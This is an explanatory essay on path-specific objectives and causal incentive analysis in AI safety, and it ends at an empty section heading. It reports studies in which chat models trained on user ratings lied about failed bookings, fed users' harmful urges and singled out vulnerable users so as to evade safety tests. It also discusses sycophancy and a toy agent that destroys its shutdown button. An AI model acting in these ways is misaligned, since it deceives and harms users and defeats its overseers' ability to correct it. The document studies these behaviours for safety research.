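# Path-specific objectives and other ways to cut causal paths in an agent's incentives

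## Causal diagrams of an agent and a worked example

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent on only some effects of its actions, depending on the causal path that produces each effect. AI safety researchers proposed it for agents that can raise their score by changing something they should leave alone. A common example is a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a user sees next. Developers often train it to get clicks. It can do this by learning what a user likes and showing more of it, or by changing the user so that later clicks are easier to get. Related methods cut the causal paths at other places. In one, the agent plans as if its actions could not affect any other decision-maker.

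*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a recommender that does well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the ones they have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests how this might work. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more of them by mixing in posts that stir up strong feelings. Training favours whatever raises the click count, so it can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it in.

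It is hard to say how often real platforms work this way, but some of the necessary conditions exist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable reverse effect, apparently in part because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. So a feed that increases engagement can also shift opinions, but the experiment does not show whether the shifted opinions caused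 any of the extra engagement. A recommender would gain from the shift only if they did. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models both directions, with recommendations shaping opinions and opinions shaping the next recommendations. In this model, users can limit the drift by consuming less, but that remedy is available to users rather than designers.

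If the designer keeps rewarding clicks but adds a penalty for bad changes to the user, someone has to specify which changes are bad. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there may be no well-defined ethical ranking of people's preferences or political views, and that building such a ranking into a product may be wrong in itself. Even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. Leaving preferences out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change them, because preferences still influence clicks, which are still rewarded.

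The problem also arises outside taste and politics. The law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a market price. A penalty for tampering with the machinery that computes the reward may be useless, since the altered machinery might no longer apply the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues call such parts of the world "delicate state", or more plainly, protected variables, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. They propose removing what the agent gains by influencing the variable, without specifying a ranking of its possible values.

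### The diagram and the model behind it

To remove the gain from one route while keeping the others, a designer first needs a map of the routes. The map is a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop (a directed acyclic graph). Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise), and the rest are ordinary variables. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision stands for information the agent has before it chooses. Utilities have no outgoing arrows. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams, mostly to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to infer what a trained system is likely to do.

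*Causality*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives a small example in which Mr Jones likes green grass and owns a sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow to the grass, which is his utility. Rain also has an arrow to the sprinkler decision, because Mr Jones can look out of the window before he decides.

The diagram records what affects what, and nothing about how much. For that one needs a structural causal influence model. It consists of the diagram plus two further things:

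- for every node except the decisions, a function that fixes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a chance input of its own (an "exogenous variable");
- a probability distribution over the chance inputs, which are independent of one another.

Only the chance inputs are random. Together with the decision, they determine every other variable. On Mr Jones's lawn, it rains with probability 30%, and the grass turns green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs.

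The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, called the policy. The policy takes what the agent observes, plus a random draw if the agent randomises, and returns an action. "Sprinkler on when dry, off when it rains" is an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total utility. Running the sprinkler in the rain as well would be equally good, since water is free in this example. Adding a policy completes the model and makes it an ordinary structural causal model, the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes.

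### Interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) sets out Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of question, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals. In the example of Mr Jones's lawn, the three kinds of question have different answers, even when all of them are about a sprinkler that is off.

Suppose a neighbour merely sees that the sprinkler is off. Given the policy, the neighbour can infer by association that it must be raining, so the grass will be green with probability 100%.

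Now suppose someone disconnects the sprinkler, whatever the weather. This is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off). In general, do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. The sprinkler's state now gives no information about rain, and the grass is green with probability 30%.

For the counterfactual, suppose that the sprinkler is on, the grass is green, and the neighbour wonders whether it would have been green without the watering. Since the sprinkler is on, the day must be dry. With the sprinkler off on that same dry day, the probability that the grass is green is 0. Every counterfactual is worked out in the same three steps: updating the chance inputs on what actually happened, making the intervention, and calculating the result.

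A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention, with the chance inputs held fixed. For example, grass(off) is the state of the grass under do(sprinkler = off). On a dry day, grass(off) is brown and grass(on) is green. Both values exist in the model, though Mr Jones will only ever see one of them.

A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another, and most work on cutting paths uses nested counterfactuals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results both directly and through attendance. One can ask how the students would do if the lecture went online and everything responded to that. One can also ask how they would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been had the lecture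 gone online, so that only attendance responded to the other choice.

In symbols, a is the action the agent takes, d is some other action, X is the variable of interest and U is the utility. X(d) is the value X would have had under d with the same chance inputs. U(a, X(d)) is the utility when X is held at that value and everything else responds to a. In the recommender example from Everitt and colleagues, this is the clicks the displayed posts would get if the user held the opinions they would have formed after seeing apolitical posts.

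Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it through everything else. Roughly, the agent has an incentive to control X if and only if the first copy makes any difference to utility.

### What cutting a path changes

Cutting a path changes only the model used to score the agent's actions. The recommender's posts still affect people exactly as before, but the model removes the arrow from the posts to the user's state of mind. The state of mind is instead given a value from another source, such as the value it would have had after a dull post. Carey describes the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable when it chooses.

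A salesman who is paid commission only on what his customers would have bought sober earns nothing extra by getting them drunk, but he may still do so for another reason or by accident. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about an agent trained on the altered score. The agent is optimal for the cut diagram, so one has to read its incentives from that diagram. But it acts in the uncut world, where it may still systematically move the protected variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish their aim from keeping the variable constant. An agent told to keep its users calm would have a reason to influence their moods, whereas the cut is meant to leave it with no reason to push them either way.

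### Three posts and two rounds of clicks

The worked example is an invented recommender that shows a user one of three posts. The inert post is so dull that nobody clicks on it, the tailored post suits the user's interests, and the inflaming post is meant to provoke them. The user either clicks or does not, and ends up either riled or calm. In a second round, the chance of a click depends only on the user's mood, and is 0.9 for a riled user and 0.5 for a calm one. Utility is the number of clicks over the two rounds.

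The diagram has two paths from the decision to utility. One runs from the post to the first click. The other runs from the post to the mood, which is the protected variable, and then to the second click. The agent observes nothing before deciding, so no arrow enters the decision and a policy is just a choice of post.

| Post | Chance of a first-round click | Chance that the user ends up riled | Chance of a second-round click | Expected clicks |
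|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tailored | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| Inflaming | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.32 |

The second-round figures are averages over the two moods. After the inert or the tailored post, the chance of a click is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. After the inflaming post, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Adding the first-round figures gives the last column. An ordinary agent maximises expected clicks by any route, so it picks the inflaming post.

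The agent chooses the inflaming post even though it gets 0.10 fewer clicks per user than the tailored post in the first round, because it gets 0.28 more in the second. The whole gain comes through users' mood. The inflaming post riles 70 percentage points more of them, and each riled user clicks an extra 0.4 times on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent would still choose the inflaming post as long as it riled more than 35% of users.

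The table is enough to determine the ordinary agent's choice, but not every counterfactual about a particular user. Suppose each user has a hidden number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. In one version of the model, the inflaming post riles everyone with a number from 1 to 8, and the inert and tailored posts rile only the users with a 1. Then one in eight of the people riled by the inflaming post would also have been riled by the inert post. In another version, the inert and tailored posts rile only the users with a 10. Every probability in the table stays the same, but none of the people riled by the inflaming post would have been riled by the inert one. An experiment that shows each user a single post cannot distinguish the two versions. Carey uses a sprinkler example to make the same general point, that models that agree about every intervention can disagree about counterfactuals. Expected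 clicks are the same in both versions, as long as the randomness in clicks is independent of the randomness in moods.

That holds for nested counterfactuals too. If the agent shows the tailored post but only the mood responds as if the post had been the inflaming one, the first round brings 0.6 expected clicks and the second 0.82, so the expected value of U(tailored, mood(inflaming)) is 1.42. That is 0.28 more than the tailored post's actual score of 1.14, and the whole difference comes from the mood. None of the three posts can score 1.42, because none both suits the user and riles them.

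## Finding the variables an agent gains by influencing

The table of expected clicks shows that the inflaming post wins through the user's mood. Designers rarely have such numbers before building a system, but they often know which variables affect which others, partly because many of these effects follow from their own design choices. Everitt and colleagues proved that the arrows in a causal influence diagram are enough to rule out some variables as ones the agent could gain by influencing. To check a variable, a designer draws the diagram and looks for a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) from the decision through that variable to a utility. The agent can gain by using the variable as a means only if such a path exists, though a path doesn't guarantee a gain.

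In the three-post example, the user's mood is on a path from the decision to a utility. Suppose the designer adds two variables to the diagram: the user's age, which affects mood but which no post can change, and a log of the posts shown, which depends on the decision but affects nothing else. Neither is on such a path, so the designer can ignore both. Clicks are also on such a path, because the path can end at the variable being checked. But the designer wants the agent to pursue clicks, not moods. The arrows don't show that difference, so someone still has to decide which variables to protect.

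### The definition and the proof

A variable on such a path may have an instrumental control incentive. Let o be what the agent observes before it decides, and let a be the action its policy then takes. In the version by Carey and colleagues, a variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is an observation o with a probability above zero and an alternative action d such that

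E[U(a, X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U(a, X(a)) | o].

The right-hand side is the utility the agent actually expects, and the left-hand side is the utility it would expect if only X responded as though the agent had chosen d. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X affects its expected utility. Statisticians call this difference the natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X.

In the three-post example, the only optimal policy is to show the inflaming post. Let d be the inert post. If the agent shows the inflaming post but the mood responds as if it had shown d, the expected clicks are 0.5 in the first round and 0.54 in the second, or 1.04 in total. This differs from the 1.32 clicks expected when the mood responds to the inflaming post, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the mood.

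An agent can have this incentive over a variable even when it behaves well. Suppose the inflaming post riled only 20% of users. It would then bring 1.08 expected clicks, so the agent would choose the tailored post, which brings 1.14. But the agent would expect 1.18 if it could show the tailored post and have users' moods respond as if to the inflaming one. Because 1.18 differs from 1.14, the incentive remains. The agent avoids riling more users only because the one post that does so gets too few clicks in the first round. If it later had a post that was both well suited to users and upsetting, it would show that post.

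Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. A diagram "admits" the incentive if at least one structural causal influence model with the diagram's arrows has it.

For the first half, suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision has no path to X, or X has no path to any utility. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X(a) with X(d) changes nothing. In the second, the replacement may change X but not any utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. This holds for every policy and every choice of functions and probabilities, so a designer can apply the result without knowing any numbers.

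For the second half, suppose there is such a path. We only need one model in which the incentive exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix everything else at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now let X behave as if the agent had chosen 0. Each later variable on the path copies the 0, so utility drops to 0. The two sides differ, so X has the incentive in this model. Therefore, no test based only on the arrows could rule out more variables than this one.

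### Value of control and intent

Decision analysts already had a related concept, the value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing the function that sets the variable, as well as its own policy. This definition ignores whether the agent can influence the variable. Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, for example, and Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it couldn't cause it.

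The graphical test for value of control requires only a path from the variable to a utility that remains after deleting any arrow that gives the decision useless information. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones's morning newspaper. If he can see whether the newspaper has arrived, there is a path from its arrival to the sprinkler decision and on to the grass. But knowing this doesn't help him decide how much to water, so the arrow is deleted, which removes the path. In a recommender's diagram, the opinions that users held before they saw any posts can have positive value of control, since they affect clicks, but they have no instrumental control incentive, because no post can change them.

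For any diagram, the test for value of control picks out every variable that the test for instrumental control picks out, and usually more. But within a particular model, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive and no value of control. In the copying model from the proof, the agent's whole score comes through X, but the agent already controls X completely, so further control would not raise its score. In the three-post example, the mood has both. An agent that could rile every user directly would show the tailored post and expect 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks instead of 1.32.

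Neither concept explains why an agent chose a particular action. That requires a concept of intent, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined causally in 2018. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues revised their definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

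The same comparison works for the posts. If the mood is held at whatever the inflaming post would produce, the tailored post brings 1.42 expected clicks, more than the inflaming post's 1.32. Riling people was therefore a reason to choose the inflaming post over the tailored one. Carey adds a reverse test, which holds the mood at what the tailored post would produce. The inflaming post then brings only 1.04 expected clicks, fewer than the tailored post's 1.14, so by this test too the agent intended to affect the mood.

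In the milder version, the inflaming post riles only 20% of users and the agent shows the tailored post. The mood still has an instrumental control incentive, as shown above, but the agent does not intend to influence it. With the mood held at what the tailored post produces, the inflaming post brings 1.04 and the inert post 0.54. Neither matches the tailored post's 1.14, so the agent did not choose the tailored post for its effect on mood.

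Ward and colleagues also correct a fault they found in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Suppose a recommender earns its reward when the user keeps watching, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the recommender, but the recommender cannot cause it. Under the earlier definition, the recommender would intend to keep people watching only in the cases where they fall asleep. Under the revised definition, an agent intends only outcomes that it believes its decision can affect, so a recommender does not intentionally anger someone whom every available post would have angered.

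Intent also depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known example from philosophy, in which a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over. Despite these differences, intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent cannot intend to influence a variable if its own model has no path from the decision through that variable to a utility.

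An AI system's picture of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues suggest guaranteeing an outcome in advance and seeing whether the system acts differently. In their test of OpenAI's GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get an ambulance.

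The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra remark probably made the request look dangerous, but taken at face value, the result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

### What the path test cannot settle

A directed path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the inflaming post riled 10% of users, the same share as the other two posts, but a different 10%. The arrow from the post to the mood would remain, because the choice of post would still determine who was riled. But the second round would bring 0.54 expected clicks whichever post the agent showed, so the mood would have no instrumental control incentive. Carey wrote in 2024 that it was still unknown how often a variable on such a path has the incentive. He suggested that the kind of argument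 used to show that exact cancellations are rare in other causal models might provide an answer.

A path does not show how strong an incentive is. If the inflaming post riled 11% of users instead of 80%, the extra riling would be worth 0.004 clicks per user instead of 0.28, but the diagram would be the same. Carey notes that people with plenty of experimental data may be able to calculate what they need directly, without the graphical test. The test is most useful to someone who knows which variables affect which but not by how much. If the diagram has the wrong arrows, for instance because it leaves out a real effect of posts on mood, the test can miss an incentive.

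The definition and the proof also assume a single decision. Carey uses a combination lock that opens at 9-9 to show what can change with two decisions. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and scores 1 if the lock opens. If it has set the first dial to 9, the second dial's position determines whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that position. If it has set the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

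Carey therefore defines four versions of the incentive at a given decision. The incentive may exist under every policy the agent could follow at its other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. Each version implies the next. The second dial does not meet the strictest version, because the agent could have started with 8, but it meets the other three.

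This matters less for ruling incentives out, because one can treat all but one of the decisions as ordinary variables and apply the single-decision test to the one that remains. If no path runs from that decision through X to a utility, X has none of the four versions of the incentive there. Everitt and colleagues also describe treating the agent's whole policy as one large decision, but then one can no longer tell which choice the incentive belongs to.

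A more awkward problem is that the result depends on what one models as the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner. This system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in a given state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it makes a single choice, which affects the next state of the world, and that state affects the reward. If the whole Q-learner is the agent and the reward is its utility, the next state is on a path from decision to utility, so it may have an instrumental control incentive.

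One can instead treat only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is no longer on the path from action to utility, so it cannot have an instrumental control incentive, though it may still have an impact incentive, a concept that also covers side effects. But the machine and its actions have not changed. It learned its estimates from rewards that depended on the next state, so its influence on that state may be just as closely fitted to getting reward as before. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, where one component chooses actions and another scores them. A designer could remove an incentive from the diagram by redrawing it, without making the system any safer. Methods for identifying which parts of a system are agents are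 meant to limit designers' freedom to do this.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Language models that learn from users' ratings provide some evidence of whether trained systems act on these incentives. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people have to read a reply before they can rate it, so their state of mind is on the path from the reply to the rating even in a single exchange. They add that the path remains if a second AI system advises the person on how to rate.

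Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones. There were four kinds of conversation:

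- In therapy conversations, users described an urge, such as drinking or gambling, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- In political conversations, they rewarded agreement with their views.
- In booking conversations, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. If they did it, they had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

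At first, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged the urges and agreed with even extreme political views. It told users that failed bookings had gone through and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices so that more users would make them.

The booking and advice results best fit the definition of an instrumental control incentive. In those conversations, the model raised its ratings by changing something between the reply and the rating, either what users believed about their booking or what they chose to do. In the therapy and political conversations, users already wanted the approval they got, so the model could score well without changing them. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and prefer to reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's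 preferences.

In another set of therapy conversations, only some users rewarded harmful replies. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background notes suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged harmful urges in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, as one would expect from a system that acts on an incentive. This targeting made the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

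Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the path from reply to rating in place. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before they could influence training. This worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

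No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call the set-up of the advice conversations unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the result with 2% of users, because a small minority of real people who rate replies in this way would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. The behaviour also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The training favoured whichever text a simulated audience preferred. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product, in each model, and the rate rose in nine of the ten cases. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of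 posts. The trained Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's. Most of the other increases in harmful content were below two percentage points.

A false claim about a product can win a sale by changing what the buyer believes, so these increases are consistent with an instrumental control incentive on beliefs. They do not show that the false claims caused the extra wins. In the tenth combination, Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share of them containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

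Some evidence also comes from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it insincere and overly supportive. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, which Willison (2025) quoted on 2 May, mentions a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

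Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much their training rewarded replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

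| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, at about one per thousand replies. People often give them as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn for no good reason. It had learned to steer conversations towards the point where people tend to give hearts, whether or not they had finished talking. The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. We cannot tell from the experiment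 whether people gave more hearts because the replies suited them better or because the replies had changed how they felt.

During training, the model maximised the output of a second model, which Han and colleagues had trained on past conversations to estimate the chance of a heart. No live users reacted to the first model's replies, so a diagram of the training run would go from the reply to the estimate to the reward, with no user on the path and no instrumental control incentive on anyone's feelings. But the estimates came from the reactions of real people. If a certain kind of reply had earned hearts by influencing people's emotions, the model could still learn to produce it, which is the same problem as with the Q-learner.

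## Writing an objective that counts only some causal paths

The path test identifies variables that an agent might gain by influencing, but the designer still has to choose which ones to protect. Farquhar and colleagues propose protecting variables that are both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. It is manipulable if an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A recommender's bandwidth use is not subtle, because a platform may know exactly how it wants to price bandwidth and can put that price in the reward. A user's political beliefs are probably both subtle and manipulable.

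Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a variable may be subtle. Its values may have no ethical ranking, we may not trust the designers to describe one, the agent may be able to disable a penalty, or the law may forbid the reward. Fifth, the designers may want to keep the variable out of the agent's job. For example, if a second system relies on a measure of the agent's performance, the agent should leave that measure alone. They compare this to asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

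Cutting the paths to a protected variable removes the agent's reason to influence it, but the agent may still do so by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also compare it to software that is safe but not secure. For example, making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a code repository prevents accidents but would not stop an intruder.

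One hypothesis is that political beliefs are fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions and can think critically about them. Preferences are not stable in the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues borrowed from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, because its users grow to like whatever the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues protect users' preferences but not their loyalty to the platform, because they think it is fine to earn loyalty through good service. Someone worried about compulsive use might want to protect loyalty too.

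### Pearl's path-specific effects

Once the designer has chosen a variable, the agent's score has to leave out whatever the agent achieves through it. The tool for this comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of his examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective.

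The manufacturer needs to know how the drug would perform if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect of the drug. A trial that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would instead measure the controlled direct effect, which doesn't account for the aspirin that patients would still take for headaches the drug didn't cause.

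The natural and controlled direct effects can differ a lot. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin held at one tablet is nonzero, because the drug then works.

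Some questions require switching off an arrow without holding any variable fixed. Suppose X affects Z, both X and Z affect W, and both Z and W affect Y. We want only the part of X's effect on Y that follows the path X → Z → W → Y. We can't hold Z fixed, because its change has to reach W, but we also can't let that change reach Y directly, because the arrow from Z to Y is not on the path.

Pearl's solution is to give different equations different values of the same variable. Let x be the new value of X, let x\* be the reference value, and let z\* be the value Z would have under x\*. Leaving out the chance inputs, which stay the same throughout, the equations become:

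- z = f_Z(x)
- w = f_W(z, x\*)
- y = f_Y(z\*, w)

For example, let Z equal X, let W equal Z + X, and let Y equal Z + 2W. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 5. In the rewritten equations, Z is 1, W is 1 + 0 = 1 and Y is 0 + 2 = 2. So the chosen path accounts for 2 of the 5 units.

The general definition works the same way. One selects a subgraph of the diagram containing the arrows to keep. Each kept arrow carries the new value of the variable it comes from, and each cut arrow carries the value that variable would have had if X had stayed at its reference value. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when X moves from its reference value to its new value in this modified model.

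### Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel

Pearl wanted to measure and predict effects. Jessica Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, considers an agent that maximises such an effect. Its example is an AI whose reward comes from a program it could rewrite. The AI should maximise its reward while ignoring any effect it has through the program's source code.

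Let A be the action, B the channel to ignore and C the outcome, which has utility U(C). Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions. Taylor defines v_d(d′) as the expected utility when the agent draws its action from d′ but B behaves as if the action came from d. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ makes v_d(d′) higher than v_d(d). The agent's choice must therefore be the best one given the state of B that the same choice would bring about.

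Taylor illustrates the rule with an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button, which is the channel to ignore. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and is higher for shutting down if someone does. The table gives the utility of Taylor's four actions for each state of the button, followed by what would really happen.

| Action | Utility if the button is pressed | Utility if it is not | Real state of the button | Real utility |
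|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 10 | 0 | Not pressed | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5 | 0 | Pressed | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | 0 | 10 | Pressed | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 0 | 9 | Not pressed | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button, for a utility of 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent makes ten paperclips, a human presses the button, and given that press, shutting down would have been better. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making ten paperclips would have been better. The only solution is to choose randomly between these two actions with equal probability. Both then have an expected score of 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

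So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But it loses a lot of real utility by doing so, because both of the actions it mixes have a real utility of 0. It scores 5 only by pairing each action with a button state that the other action produced.

A comment on the post identifies another problem. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. (The comment uses letters instead of these numbers.) The agent has no influence on the button, so there is no causal path through it to cut. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 1.5.

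The whole-policy version of Taylor's rule draws the state of the button separately from the coin that the agent observes, so the coin carries no information about the button. Following the coin scores 0.75 and always making paperclips scores 1, so the agent ignores the coin. An AI that used this rule would also ignore signs that its operators were about to shut it down, even if it could use those signs to limit the damage.

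*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, suggests making B artificially independent of the agent's action. The reply notes that this requires assuming a distribution over the agent's actions, because B actually depends on them. The designer therefore has to decide what to assume the agent did when working out the state of B.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues make that assumption explicit by choosing a default action. They combine it with Pearl's definition to obtain a score for each action the agent could take. To calculate the score, the designer:

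1. draws the causal influence diagram and selects the arrows to keep, so that no path runs from the current decision to the protected variables;
2. chooses a default action, written ā;
3. fills in a policy for the agent's later decisions, namely the one it currently expects to follow, so that only one decision remains open;
4. works out the values that the protected variables, together called Z, would take under ā;
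5. calculates total utility for each action a, with Z held at those values and everything else responding to a.

The path-specific objective is the path-specific effect on total utility of taking a instead of ā. Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 reduces this to a simpler expression. In the rewritten model, every arrow that could carry the effect of a to Z carries its default value instead, so Z takes the value Z(ā). All the other variables respond to a in the normal way, given that value of Z. Total utility in the rewritten model is therefore U(a, Z(ā)), and the effect of choosing a over ā is

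U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā).

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The agent can therefore maximise U(a, Z(ā)), which is ordinary utility with the protected variables set to the values they would have under the default.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, in which X responds to another action d instead of a. The path-specific objective builds in that substitution for every action, with the default action as d. The agent's actual influence on Z therefore doesn't affect its score.

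Unlike Taylor's rule, the objective does not require the agent to choose at random, because the assumed state of the button doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. It also lets the agent use evidence such as the coin. In the paperclip game, suppose the default is to shut down at once. The button then counts as not pressed, and the four actions score 0, 0, 10 and 9. The agent makes ten paperclips, but the human presses the button, so the real utility is still 0. The result also depends on the default. If the default were to make ten paperclips, the button would count as pressed and the agent would shut down at once.

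In the coin game, Z(ā) and the agent's observation come from the same chance inputs. If the coin lands heads, the button will be pressed under the default too, so an agent that observes heads makes a paperclip. The agent can use any information about a protected variable that does not come from its own influence on that variable.

Farquhar and colleagues describe Taylor's proposal as a special case of theirs. Taylor mostly considered single decisions and did not divide the world into protected and unprotected parts that influence each other over time.

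### Which arrows to cut over many steps

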